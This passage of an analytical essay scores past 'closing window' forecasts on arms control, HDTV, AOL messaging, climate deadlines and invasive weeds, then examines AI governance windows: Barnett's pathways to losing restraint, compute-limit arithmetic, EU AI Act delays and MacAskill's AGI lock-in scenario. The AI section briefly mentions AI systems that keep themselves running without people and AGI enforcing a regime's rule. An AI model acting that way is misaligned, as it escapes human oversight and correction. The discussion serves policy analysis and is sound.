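- **Held:** by the stated time the choice had become impossible, or too expensive to be worth making, and it has stayed that way.
- **Closed and later reopened:** the choice was out of reach at the stated time, but people made it later.
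- **Never closed:** the choice was still available after the stated time, or the loss that was supposed to follow from missing it did not happen.
- **Untestable:** the wording or the course of events leaves no way to tell, or the date is still to come.

The mark reflects whether the forecast was accurate, not whether the advice was good, because a government can be wise to act on a warning that later proves false, just as a homeowner can be wise to insure a house that never burns down.

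| Claim | Time limit | What happened | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| The superpowers must stop multiple-warhead missiles before testing ends (1969–70) | End of flight tests | Both sides deployed them; treaties later cut their numbers | Closed, later partly reopened |
| Soviet missiles will open a "window of vulnerability" (late 1970s) | Early 1980s | American silos stayed exposed and no attack came | Untestable |
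| Losing high-definition television will cost the US its chip industry (1988) | 2010 | The US had 48% of world chip sales, more than in the best case forecast | Never closed |
| Losing high-definition television will halve the US share of personal computers (1988) | 2010 | The share roughly halved, for reasons that may have had nothing to do with television | Untestable |
| AOL will dominate advanced instant messaging (2001) | End of a rulemaking | AOL's share fell, to under 1% by 2011 | Never closed |
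| Existing plants will use up the carbon allowance for 2°C (2011) | 2017 | The forecaster moved the date, then described a route to a stricter target | Never closed |
| Emissions must start to fall or the Paris goals become "almost unattainable" (2017) | 2020 | Emissions dipped in the pandemic, then passed their old peak | Untestable |
| The world has 12 years to avoid climate catastrophe (2018) | 2030 | The date is still to come | Untestable |

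### High-definition television

In June 1988 the American Electronics Association, a trade group with 3,500 members, said the United States had to catch up with Japan in advanced television. It called the effort a "last window of opportunity", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Industry Seeks Major Role in New TV Technology*. Executives at the meeting recalled that American companies had pioneered the video recorder and then lost it, along with some 35 related technologies, to Sony and Toshiba.

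Later that year the association quantified the warning, according to the trade publication Tech Monitor. It predicted that if American firms won less than 10 per cent of the market for high-definition television (HDTV), the country's share of the personal computer market would fall from 70 per cent to 35 per cent by 2010. It said American firms would need half of the HDTV market to keep the 70 per cent share, and that the industry had five to ten years to catch up.

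The argument was that a company that makes millions of television sets buys or builds millions of chips and screens, gets better at making them, and can then undercut its rivals in computers. This learning is the increasing return in Arthur's model, carried over from one industry to another.

At the request of Congress, the Congressional Budget Office examined the forecast, along with two others of the HDTV market. Its economist Philip Webre calculated in *The Scope of the High-Definition Television Market and Its Implications for Competitiveness* (1989) that HDTV sets would use less than 1 per cent of the world's chips in 2010. By the association's own figures, winning half of the American HDTV market instead of a tenth would add $272 million in chip sales. Yet the association assumed that this difference would decide whether American firms sold $124 billion of chips of all kinds or only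 $62 billion. For that to be true, each extra dollar of HDTV chip sales would have had to bring in more than $200 of other chip sales.

The link between the industries rested on the opinions of a panel of executives and engineers about how far American market shares would fall. They thought the US share of personal computers could halve as early as 1990, a year in which the association expected Americans to buy 1,000 HDTV sets. Webre also doubted that the new sets would sell as fast as forecast, since video recorders had failed with consumers for ten years before sales took off. His report drew immediate criticism from an industry group and from congressmen who wanted more federal money for the technology.

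The chip forecast was too low for both outcomes of the television contest. *The Semiconductor Industry in the United States* reports that American companies sold $144 billion of chips in 2010, out of a world market of $299 billion. That is 48 per cent, against a forecast of 20 per cent if they lost in television and 40 per cent if they won. The chip makers' trade association, SIA (2025), reports that American firms lost 19 points of world market share in the 1980s and were back at 50 per cent by 1997. In 1989 a forecaster could easily have mistaken the Japanese lead in chips for lock-in, but it lasted about a decade.

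The forecast for personal computers came much closer on the number, but its explanation is unproven. domain-b's *PC sales growth in fourth quarter hit by tablets surge* (2011) reports Gartner figures in which the two largest American makers, HP and Dell, had 17.9 and 12.0 per cent of the machines shipped in 2010. Apple's sales bring the American total to about a third, close to the 35 per cent that the association had predicted. But part of the fall in the American share came in 2005, when IBM sold its personal computer business to the Chinese firm Lenovo, and nobody has shown that television screens contributed to the fall. The association was asking for money to act on the cause, so its forecast needed to be right about the cause as well as the number.

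It is hard to check even whether the condition was met. By 2010 one of the biggest sellers of flat-panel televisions in the United States was Vizio, a Californian company whose sets were made in Asia. Webre had already complained that analysts usually assign a product to the country of the company's shareholders, wherever its factories and laboratories are. American firms may have passed 10 per cent by that definition, but they almost certainly didn't if products are assigned to the country where they are made.

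The technology also changed. Japan had spent twenty years developing an analogue broadcasting system, but in 1990 American engineers proposed a fully digital one. The United States adopted a digital standard in 1996, and Japan eventually gave up its analogue service, having learned a great deal about a system that nobody else wanted. Webre was wrong about some things too. He expected most sets sold in America to be built there because picture tubes are bulky and fragile, but flat panels removed that advantage, as he had said they might.

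### AOL's instant messaging

In January 2001 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved the merger of AOL, then the leading internet provider, with the media company Time Warner, and attached a condition about instant messaging. Instant messaging services let people see which of their friends are online and exchange short texts with them. AOL ran by far the largest one and blocked rival services from connecting to it.

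The FCC explained how such a market could tip. When several services are about the same size, each gains by connecting to the others. Once one is much larger, it can refuse to connect. Its own users lose a little, because most of their friends are on the same service, while users of the small services lose contact with nearly everybody. Those users then move to the large service, and the market tips. The FCC added that in one-to-one messaging a network's strength grows with the square of its size, and it gave the QWERTY keyboard as an example of a technology that persists for a very long time.

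AOL replied that people could use several services at once, that groups of friends could move together, and that any company with a long customer list could enter the market. The FCC rejected all three points. It said that using several services was a nuisance and that groups could move together only if their members had identical lists of friends. It also saw no evidence of a new technology that might draw users away en masse, as had happened in other markets.

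The FCC was worried about the next generation of services, such as video calls, which AOL could launch with the backing of Time Warner's cable network and films. AOL wanted the FCC to address the issue in a rulemaking for the whole industry. The FCC answered that by the time a rulemaking ended, AOL's domination might "be beyond correction by marketplace forces". So it barred the merged company from offering streaming video through instant messaging until the company either let rivals connect or showed that the condition no longer served the public.

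Few closing-window claims have such a clear test. To use market share as evidence, AOL had to show at least four consecutive months in which it was not dominant. Without an earlier decision, the condition would expire in January 2006.

AOL applied for release in April 2003, with these figures from the audience measurement firm Media Metrix:

| Date | AOL's share of instant messaging |
|---|---|
| June 1999 | 100% |
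| March 2000 | 75.3% |
| December 2000 | 61.5% |
| February 2003 | 58.5% |

The 100 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because Yahoo and Microsoft launched their services only in June and July 1999. Most of the later fall in AOL's share came before the FCC imposed its condition. In 2001 the FCC noted that AOL's presence was still growing, which was true of its number of users, though its share was shrinking.

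The majority lifted the condition in the FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2003). They reasoned that if the market were tipping, the largest firm should gain share, or at least users, as the market grew. AOL had lost both, and its users had fallen by 2 per cent in four months while Microsoft's had risen by 10 per cent.

Powell went further in *Statement of Chairman Michael K. Powell*, arguing that even stable market shares would disprove tipping. That can't be right as a general rule, because VHS's share of production held level from 1978 to 1979 and the format later took almost the whole market. AOL's falling share was good evidence that it had not yet passed the point of no return, but a level share would have shown very little.

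The two dissenting commissioners, Copps and Adelstein, drew the opposite conclusion from the same figures. In *Statement of Commissioners Michael J. Copps and Jonathan S. Adelstein*, they pointed out that AOL still had more users than all its rivals combined, as it had in 2001. They thought a loss of a few points in two years fell far short of the "clear and convincing evidence" that the FCC had demanded.

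The disagreement was partly about what market share means when people use several services. Media Metrix counted 51 million users for AOL and 36 million for its two main rivals together, which gave AOL a share of 58.5 per cent. A survey found that a fifth of AOL's users also had another service. If so, about 10 million of the rivals' users also used AOL, and AOL reached at least two-thirds of all users of the three services. The telephone company BellSouth argued that this overlap made the rivals look stronger than they were. The majority replied that people willing to run two services are not locked in to either. Both arguments are sound, since the overlap shows that AOL reached more users than its share suggested but had a weaker hold on them.

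The prediction that AOL would become unbeatable by refusing to connect with others proved wrong. AOL was free to offer video after 2003 but never came to dominate it. By 2011 its best-known service, AOL Instant Messenger, had less than 1 per cent of the market, according to Smithsonian Magazine, which reports the view that AOL's reluctance to work with outside developers had stifled the service. Fortune (2017) reported that the service closed in December 2017, weakened by competition from newer products such as Facebook Messenger and Slack.

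This claim is marked "never closed", but the window may have stayed open because the condition worked. For two and a half years AOL could not offer the service that worried the FCC, and Microsoft and Yahoo used the time to launch theirs. Ordinary text messaging is a better test because the condition did not cover it. AOL's share fell there too, although it had the largest network and kept it closed to rivals.

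The FCC had also expected its condition to do little harm if the forecast proved wrong. It reasoned that if Microsoft and Yahoo grew strong, AOL would have good reason to connect with them and so escape the ban. They did grow, but the services stayed separate. Powell noted that the rivals had little incentive to connect, since doing so would have let AOL into the video market.

### First movers and the search monopoly

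The FCC had credited AOL with a first-mover advantage and expected the merger to give it another. Many investors in the late 1990s believed the same of internet companies and financed heavy losses so that a firm could be first and biggest in its field. That belief rarely came with a date, so it fails the scoring rule. But it implies that the first firm in a market tends to keep it, and the marketing scholars Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis had tested this before the boom began.

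*Pioneer Advantage* (1993) traced about 500 brands in 50 product categories through contemporary records. Almost half of the pioneers had failed, and pioneers' average market share was about 10 per cent. The firms that led early in a market's growth had an average share of about 28 per cent, and they had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer.

Earlier research had found a large advantage for pioneers, mostly because it surveyed companies that still existed. Those surveys missed pioneers that had gone bankrupt, and people at a successful latecomer may sincerely believe that their company was first. Golder and Tellis avoided both problems by using accounts written at the time. Their categories were mostly consumer goods without strong network effects, though, so the pattern they found might not have applied to internet companies. AOL's fall from 100 per cent to under 1 per cent in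 twelve years is one case where it did.

A more recent dispute shows how a new technology can change the value of intervening. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in internet search, largely by paying companies such as Apple to make its search engine the default. The Justice Department then asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and warned that Google could otherwise extend its dominance into generative AI. The warning is not in the table because the department named no date.

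In his September 2025 ruling on remedies, Mehta refused to order the sale. He wrote that generative AI had changed the course of the case, because people had begun asking chatbots the questions they used to ask search engines. The chatbot companies had more money and better technology to challenge Google than any conventional search company had had in decades. He took this as a reason for restraint, but also as a reason to bar Google from signing exclusive deals for its AI products like those it had used for search. The remedies run for six years.

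Mehta remarked that the case required him to predict the future, which judges are not good at. In 2001 the FCC correctly saw no sign of a technology that could overtake AOL, but it wrongly took this to mean that none would arrive in time.

### Warheads and missile silos

The campaign against multiple-warhead missiles had to succeed before testing ended. These missiles, known as MIRVs, can send each warhead to a different target, and the United States began testing them in 1968. Satellites could count missile silos but not the warheads on each missile, whereas other instruments could observe flight tests. A ban on testing was therefore easy to check, unlike a ban on deployment. Once one side had tested the weapon enough to trust it, the other side could never be sure that it had not been deployed.

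In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging the president to seek a mutual halt. The United States deployed its first multiple-warhead missiles that June, and the 1972 arms agreement did not limit them. The Soviet Union tested its own multiple warheads in 1973 and soon deployed them on much larger missiles. Henry Kissinger, who had run the negotiations, later said he wished he had thought harder about the consequences.

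The forecast was correct for the 1970s, but it is less clear that the window was ever open. At the talks in 1970, each government proposed a ban that the other was sure to reject. The American proposal required inspectors on Soviet soil, which Moscow had always refused. The Soviet proposal banned production and deployment but still allowed tests, which would have let the Soviets catch up.

Negotiators later found ways around the verification problem. The treaty of 1979, which the United States never ratified, counted every missile as carrying multiple warheads if its type had ever flown with them. The START treaty of 1991 added inspections and cut the number of warheads. A treaty to ban multiple warheads on land-based missiles was signed in 1993 but never came into force. In 2014 the United States finished returning its land-based missiles to a single warhead each, though its submarine missiles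 still carry several, as do many Russian missiles of both kinds. At most, the evidence shows that the window partly reopened, and that took about twenty years.

Those large Soviet missiles led American critics of arms control to warn in the late 1970s that by the early 1980s the Soviet Union would be able to destroy nearly all of America's land-based missiles with a fraction of its own. They called this the window of vulnerability, and Ronald Reagan campaigned on it in 1980. This window was a period of danger that would open unless the United States acted first, so the argument also called for action by a deadline.

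In 1983 a commission appointed by Reagan and led by the retired general Brent Scowcroft assessed American forces as a whole. It accepted that the silos were exposed but pointed out that submarines and bombers were not exposed in the same way. It also noted that an enemy could not hit silos and bomber bases by surprise at the same moment. It recommended putting a new missile, the MX, into existing silos of the kind that critics had called vulnerable.

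No attack came, but that doesn't refute the warning, because a danger that raises the risk of war from, say, 1 per cent to 3 per cent would usually pass without a war. The Scowcroft Commission's argument is a better reason to doubt the warning, since it shows that the critics had assessed one part of the American forces in isolation.

### Deadlines for the climate

Power stations and factories last for decades, so their lock-in depends more on the age of equipment than on network effects. In its 2011 *World Energy Outlook*, the International Energy Agency added up the carbon dioxide that existing plants, buildings and vehicles would emit over their normal working lives. The total was four-fifths of the emissions allowed by 2035 on a path with an even chance of keeping warming to 2°C. The agency projected that, without new policies, equipment in place by 2017 would use up the rest. Its chief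 economist, Fatih Birol, said the door would then close for good.

The agency also estimated the cost of delay, which advocates of early action seldom do. By its estimate, every dollar of investment that power companies avoided before 2020 would require an extra $4.30 afterwards to make up for the additional emissions. This gives a figure for how *C*(*t*) rises, but it covers only two periods and has no error range.

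A year later the agency said that rapid improvements in energy efficiency could postpone full lock-in until 2022. In 2018, a year after it had expected the whole allowance to be gone, it calculated that existing equipment would use up almost all of it. In 2021 it published a route to the stricter 1.5°C limit and called the route narrow but still achievable.

These statements can all be true, because the 2017 date assumed that owners would run their plants for a normal lifetime, and an owner can close a coal plant early at a cost. The agency had dated the point after which the world would need to start scrapping working equipment to stay within the limit. Calling that a closed door implied that staying within the limit would become impossible, rather than increasingly expensive. The table lists the claim as "never closed" based on the agency's own later reports, and a critic who thinks those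 reports are too optimistic would mark it differently.

Seven prominent figures in climate policy set another deadline in the journal Nature in 2017. They wrote that if emissions kept rising beyond 2020, or even stayed level, the Paris temperature goals would become "almost unattainable". Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) revisited the essay when the three years were up and asked what should follow. Emissions fell that year because of the pandemic, but by 2022 they had passed their old peak. Of all the claims in the table, this one comes closest to having held. The warning looks increasingly sound for the 1.5°C goal, since 2024 was the first calendar year to average more than that. But the Paris Agreement also aims to stay well below 2°C, and "almost unattainable" doesn't specify a probability for either goal.

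The most famous deadline came from an October 2018 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. The IPCC estimated that warming would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the current rate. Newspapers turned this into "12 years" to avoid catastrophe. *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) traces the deadline back to diplomats' agreement to prevent "dangerous" warming. Scientists turned that goal first into a temperature, then into a budget of carbon dioxide, and finally into the time left before the budget runs out at present emissions.

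The last step reduced a range of 12 to 34 years to its lowest figure, and it turned the date when the temperature would reach a certain level into a date after which action would be useless. The same report also found that emissions would have to fall by about 45 per cent between 2010 and 2030 to avoid going much beyond 1.5°C. This gives the 2030 deadline more support than Asayama and colleagues allow, though action after 2030 would still be useful.

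The deadline in a carbon-budget countdown depends on the emissions that the warning is meant to reduce. Suppose the remaining budget is 400 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and the world emits 40 billion tonnes a year, so the countdown shows ten years. If emissions then fall by 10 per cent every year, the yearly amounts of 40, 36, 32.4 and so on never add up to more than 400 billion tonnes, and the countdown never reaches zero.

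Governments can also move the deadline without cutting emissions. They can redefine success to let the temperature exceed the limit temporarily, or they can reflect sunlight away from Earth, which holds the temperature steady while carbon dioxide continues to build up. Asayama and colleagues compare this to borrowing time, and say the only way to give it back is to remove the carbon dioxide later on a huge scale.

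They mainly fear that people will stop believing climate scientists when a deadline passes and life continues as normal. This is plausible, but their article is a commentary and offers no evidence that earlier missed deadlines had this effect. They concede that the deadline may have helped to create the youth climate movement. Nobody has measured whether the deadline gained more support than it will eventually lose.

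Rode and Fischbeck (2021), in *Apocalypse now?*, collected 79 predictions of climate catastrophe made since 1970 and found that 48 had expired by the end of 2020 without the catastrophe. The count cannot give a success rate because, as they point out, people can only observe apocalyptic forecasts failing. Nobody would be around to score a correct one. Many of the predictions also concern when disaster will strike, whereas the *Nature* essay predicted no particular event in 2020, only that the goals would slip out of reach. A tally of disasters that didn't happen can't settle whether that prediction was right.

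Rode and Fischbeck also found that forecasts that mention uncertainty have a smaller presence online, and that scientists mention it far more often than other people do. The deadlines the public remembers therefore come disproportionately from the people who hedged least. A list of past claims assembled from memory or a web search will have the same bias.

### Why the table gives no base rate

The base rate for closing-window claims is the share that turn out to be right. Four of the eight claims in the table are testable, and in one of those four the window closed, at least for a time. Even if the four were a random sample, one success would be consistent with a true base rate between about 1 and 80 per cent.

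The closing-window claims on record are not a random sample, because writers remember the warnings that were dramatic or that later embarrassed somebody. An accurate warning about a technical standard that only a few engineers cared about would leave little trace. The record is therefore probably skewed towards failed warnings, whereas the history of standards is skewed towards lasting lock-in, which gets more attention than quiet reversal.

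A correct warning can also look like a false alarm if a government acts on it and prevents what it predicted. Suppose 40 of 100 warnings are correct, and governments act on half of those 40 and keep the choice open. Scoring the outcomes would then give 20 correct warnings and 80 false alarms, making forecasters look half as reliable as they are. The AOL condition might be such a case, though the evidence from text messaging suggests otherwise. The HDTV warning is a cleaner test because the federal government never provided the $1.35 billion in loans, guarantees and research money that the industry had requested. Even there, other policies, including federal support for the research consortium Sematech, may have helped American chip makers recover.

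The scores also depend on what "closed" means. The window on multiple warheads closed in 1970 and has stayed closed if the word means that the superpowers did not ban the weapon, but it was open again by 1991 if the word means that they could no longer limit it. The FCC's commissioners disagreed about AOL while looking at the same figures. Two careful people could apply the rule above to these eight claims and disagree on three or four of them.

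To calculate a proper base rate, researchers would have to collect every claim of one type as it is made, such as every merger decision in which a regulator predicts that a market will tip. They would have to specify in advance what counts as closing, as the FCC did when it asked for four consecutive months without dominance. They would also have to follow every case with equal care, whether or not anyone acted.

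### Windows measured in hectares

Biologists who fight invasive plants have something close to a track record of closing-window claims. A foreign weed that is easy to remove from a garden becomes almost impossible to remove once it covers a county, so every new infestation has a closing window. *When is eradication of exotic pest plants a realistic goal?* (Rejmánek and Pitcairn, 2002) uses records from the California Department of Food and Agriculture, which tried to eradicate 53 separate infestations of 18 species between 1972 and 2000 and recorded its failures along with its successes.

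Its staff could usually eradicate infestations smaller than one hectare. They succeeded with about a third of those between 1 and 100 hectares and about a quarter of those between 100 and 1,000. Beyond 1,000 hectares, Rejmánek and Pitcairn thought success very unlikely with any realistic budget, though they would still attempt eradication for the most harmful species.

The data have strengths that most closing-window claims lack. "Eradicated" has a plain meaning, people can measure an infestation's size on the day they find it, and one agency did the work under roughly similar conditions. Still, 53 cases spread over several size bands leave wide margins of error. The agency also chose which infestations to attack and presumably preferred those it had some hope of beating, so the true odds for a typical infestation may be worse.

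The odds of success drop sharply at around one hectare, then decline slowly over the next thousandfold increase in area, so the results don't show a single moment when the window closes. When a weed spreads from 50 hectares to 500, the chance of success falls much less than when it spreads from half a hectare to 5, although the cost of trying rises a great deal.

To turn a patch's size into a date, an official also needs to know how fast the plant spreads. A one-hectare patch that grows by 30 per cent a year reaches 100 hectares in about 18 years, while one that grows by 15 per cent a year takes about 33. Biologists can estimate the growth rate by mapping the same patch in two consecutive years.

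## Window claims about AI governance and deployment

Biologists can estimate when the window for eradicating a weed will close because they can measure the patch and how fast it grows. People who warn of closing windows in AI rarely have comparable figures for either. They warn that governments may lose the power to restrain or regulate the technology, or that the people and organisations using it may become unable to do without it.

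### Fifteen ways to lose an option

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that favours an international halt to the most advanced AI development. His paper *The Closing Window* leaves aside whether governments should restrain AI now. He asks whether they still could if they later decided to, and he answers by describing what restraint would take:

- Governments ban training runs that use more than a set amount of computation.
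- They gather AI chips into data centres that inspectors can monitor, and they track every new chip from the factory.
- They restrict research that would let people build powerful models with less computation.
- They let rival states check all of this.

The plan concentrates on training because training is much easier to police than use. A leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a handful of chips can run it afterwards. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to watch almost every small cluster in the world. Deleting the model wouldn't help much, because the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and ordinary training leaves copies on many machines. Nobody yet knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy is gone.

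Barnett lists 15 pathways by which governments could lose the option of restraint, and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

- **Almost impossible (5):** continued progress in algorithms; new paradigms, including models that become more capable by running for longer; the development of catastrophically dangerous models; the release of such models; and the release of AI systems that can keep themselves running without people.
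- **Difficult (6):** losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; training methods that spread the work over many small clusters; failed restrictions on research; society's dependence on AI and public support for it; and geopolitical change.
- **Reversible (4):** tricks that defeat the monitoring of chips; the political influence of AI companies; states' refusal to accept inspection; and weak enforcement.

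These ratings are Barnett's judgements, and he attaches no cost or probability to them. Something he rates "reversible" could still take a long time to reverse. He points to the START treaties as a precedent for intrusive inspection between rivals, but Moscow took about two decades to accept American inspectors.

Barnett also charts which pathways could cause or worsen others. Eight could lead directly to the development of a catastrophically dangerous model, an outcome he rates almost impossible to reverse. He classes two of those eight as reversible. A government that refuses inspectors can change its mind, but a model trained in the meantime will still exist. The rating of a single pathway is therefore a poor guide to how long the whole window lasts.

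The window also may not be open now. Barnett thinks today's leaders are unlikely to accept the inspections his plan requires, though they might if they came to fear a race to catastrophe. Restraint must be technically feasible and politically acceptable at the same time. If the technical means last until 2032 and the political will arrives in 2030, and each date could be wrong by two years either way, the period when restraint is possible could be six years long or might never exist.

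Barnett's evidence that the window is closing consists of trends. Smuggling and legal sales are spreading chips to more countries, and companies keep publishing research on training across scattered machines while racing to automate AI research. These trends make it likely that restraint is getting harder, but they don't show how much harder it gets each year. Barnett admits that there are no clear "points of no return" and that governments may notice a threshold only after they have passed it. He concludes that they should act early by tracking chips, keeping chip-making concentrated in a few places, developing ways to monitor chips and talking to rival states. These steps would keep a halt possible without committing anybody to one, and he expects them to cost relatively little.

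Because he names no date, his claim can't be scored in the way that the FCC's forecast about AOL can.

### Putting one pathway into numbers

Algorithmic progress is the easiest pathway to calculate. As researchers find more efficient methods, developers need less computation to reach the same level of ability, so a limit on computation permits more capable models every year, even if nobody breaks the rules. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year.

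To turn that into a window, one also needs the margin, which is how much more computation a dangerous model would take than the limit allows. Barnett does not give one. If the margin is *M* and the requirement falls by a factor of *g* each year, the limit stops working after

*t* = ln *M* / ln *g*

years. With an invented margin of 1,000, that is 6.3 years at Barnett's slowest rate and 1.7 years at his fastest. The table gives the window in years for other values.

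| Margin | Needs fall 3-fold a year | 10-fold a year | 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 6.3 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| 100,000 | 10.5 | 5.0 | 2.8 |

The last row roughly corresponds to the point where a single consumer chip could train a dangerous model, which Barnett thinks would make limits on computation unworkable. If the first dangerous model needed as much computation as a model that now takes 100,000 chips, algorithms would have to improve about 100,000-fold before one chip could train it in the same time. Consumer chips are slower and have less memory, which would lengthen the window, but a developer willing to wait longer would shorten it.

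The two ends of the range measure somewhat different things. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the computation needed to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. That is a little under a threefold fall each year, so a margin of 1,000 would last about 6.6 years, or anywhere from 4 to nearly 12. The figure of 60 comes from Aaron Scher's 2025 estimate of catch-up progress, meaning how quickly later developers can match an existing model. Some of that speed may come from learning from the stronger model's outputs. A ban on training the stronger model would remove that source, so progress under the ban would probably be slower than 60-fold.

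Other work suggests slower progress for small developers. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that most of the efficiency gains they could account for between 2012 and 2023 came from the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run, so a rate of progress measured on the largest runs may overstate the gains for runs below a legal limit.

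Even with a better estimate of the rate, the margin would remain unknown, because nobody knows how much computation the first dangerous model will take. A tenfold error in the margin moves the date by 2.1 years if progress is threefold a year, but by only about seven months if it is 60-fold a year. If progress is fast, the window is short whatever the margin, and a rough estimate of the margin is enough.

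Governments could also lower the limit as algorithms improve. A tenfold cut would gain the same 2.1 years or seven months. Each cut forbids more harmless research and requires inspectors to find smaller clusters. A schedule that estimated these burdens for each cut would provide the kind of curve a closing-window argument needs, but no one seems to have drawn one up.

### The law that Europe amended

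The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, published ten scenarios of how AI might develop. In *The closing window for AI governance*, which draws out their common themes, CFG argues that legislation takes years while AI changes in months. It estimates that each year developers have been using four to five times more computation and algorithms have become three times more efficient, and it multiplies the two to get a 12- to 15-fold annual gain. It concludes that the window for shaping the outcome is "rapidly narrowing".

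The 12- to 15-fold figure would be wrong for the formula above, because a limit on computation would stop the first of its two components. The figure is also a gain in inputs. CFG describes it as a gain in capability, which assumes that capability rises in proportion to inputs.

CFG names no closing date either. Unlike most advocates of early action, it warns that the European Union's AI Act, which took over three years to pass, may have come too soon and could lock institutions into rules that don't suit the way AI develops. It also predicted that the Act "will be difficult to amend", a prediction that has since been tested.

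The EU published the AI Act in July 2024 and amended it on 29 May 2026. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules for high-risk uses listed in the Act now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, 16 and 12 months earlier.

One reason was that the technical standards weren't ready. The European Commission had asked the standards bodies in May 2023 to deliver them by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025. They published one standard in October 2026 and were still working on the rest. The problem resembles that of David's "blind giant", a government that has the power to shape a technology before it knows enough to do so well.

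Taken literally, then, CFG was wrong about how hard the Act would be to amend. But lawmakers mostly changed its dates. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they delayed what she thinks are excessive demands on high-risk systems without fixing them. Lawmakers also made the Act stricter in places, such as on non-consensual intimate deepfakes, as ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* describes. Deadlines may therefore be easy to move while the basic design stays the same, as Greenstein argues about standards that engineers revise piece by piece. One amendment isn't enough to tell whether the design is locked in or most lawmakers simply like it.

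### When the past may be a poor guide

Much of the evidence on lasting choices comes from historical cases, such as the referendums in which Freitas-Groff found that a narrow win still mattered a century later. The philosopher William MacAskill argues that AI could make such evidence obsolete. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he disputes the view that the effects of present choices will fade because societies have always kept changing. He compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably for a while and then settles in one slot.

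MacAskill thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove the causes of flux. Rulers die, they can't fix the values of the next generation, and the institutions they leave behind drift away from their aims. In his example, the world's dominant power wants to preserve a constitution forever. It trains an AGI to enforce the constitution, gives it control over the military and police, and stores copies in many places. It periodically restarts an original copy to check that the working versions haven't drifted. MacAskill likens this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of asking the Supreme Court what they meant.

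Like Finnveden and colleagues, MacAskill thinks a government could secure its power in stages, first for 10 years, then 20, then 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If they are right, the point of no return could come well before anyone has the technology to make a regime permanent.

Whether such a government lasts depends on how its chance of losing power changes from one stage to the next. If the chance is 5 per cent in every stage, the government has about a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten stages, which add up to more than 10,000 years. But its chance of surviving for ever is zero, because the risk keeps accumulating. If the risk starts at 5 per cent and halves at each stage, the government has about a 90 per cent chance of never falling. The risk in the first ten years is the same in both cases, so watching that decade wouldn't tell an observer which case applied.

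MacAskill's main estimate is that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover. That is, he expects events in the next few decades to settle a good part of how well the future goes. He presents the figure as his own view and does not derive it from data.

MacAskill lists rulers who tried to entrench an ideology, including Mary I of England, Hitler and Pol Pot. All three regimes fell, and Elizabeth I reversed Mary's religious policy within a few years. The examples are good evidence that powerful people will try to control the future, but not that they will succeed. His explanation of why they would succeed next time relies on AGI, and requires someone to build a system that reliably enforces its instructions for centuries.

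Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects to scenarios in which people gradually and irreversibly lose influence to AI. He argues that these scenarios include feedback that makes the drift worse, such as companies replacing workers and then needing people's consent less, but leave out feedback that slows it, such as strikes, political movements, and people turning against a technology because they feel pushed into it. He expects AI's path to branch and sometimes reverse. He is criticising other writers, but the point also applies to MacAskill's hegemon, which would have to survive years of opposition before its machinery was in place.

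Jedlička's objection doesn't include an estimate of how strong resistance would be, and he expects lock-in to be one of the mechanisms that matter. An AGI that controlled the police could also suppress that resistance. The disagreement is therefore mostly about the years before such a system exists, and historical evidence still applies to those years.

If MacAskill is right that the old patterns will end, neither the false alarms about television and chips nor the long-lasting effects of referendums show how worried we should be about AI, and only the mechanism can support his claim.

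### Eighteen months from October 2024

One window claim about AI has a deadline. On 31 October 2024 the AI company Anthropic wrote that governments should act on AI policy "in the next eighteen months" and that the window for preventing risks proactively was closing fast. The eighteen months ran out at the end of April 2026.

Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* based its call for urgent action on how quickly models were improving. The best score on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, had risen from about 2 per cent to 49 per cent in a year. Anthropic recalled its warning, made about a year earlier, that models might pose real risks in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons within two to three years. It wanted governments to require developers to publish safety policies and test results, with some way to check their accuracy. It also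 predicted that delay might lead to hasty, badly designed regulation that hampered progress without preventing harm.

Governments did some of this in time. California, New York and Illinois passed laws requiring developers to be open about safety. Anthropic endorsed California's law, SB 53, though it would have preferred a federal one. The EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The United States had no comparable federal statute when the eighteen months ended.

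On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding". The accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, and mentions future laws or regulations only vaguely. It is voluntary, and the companies police themselves through internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Anthropic's chief executive signed it but told reporters that it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026).

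By the criteria used for the television and instant-messaging claims, this claim rates as "never closed". Governments could still regulate after April 2026, and some were preparing to. The hasty regulation that Anthropic feared had not arrived. Washington responded with a voluntary page to what Basu calls the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet.

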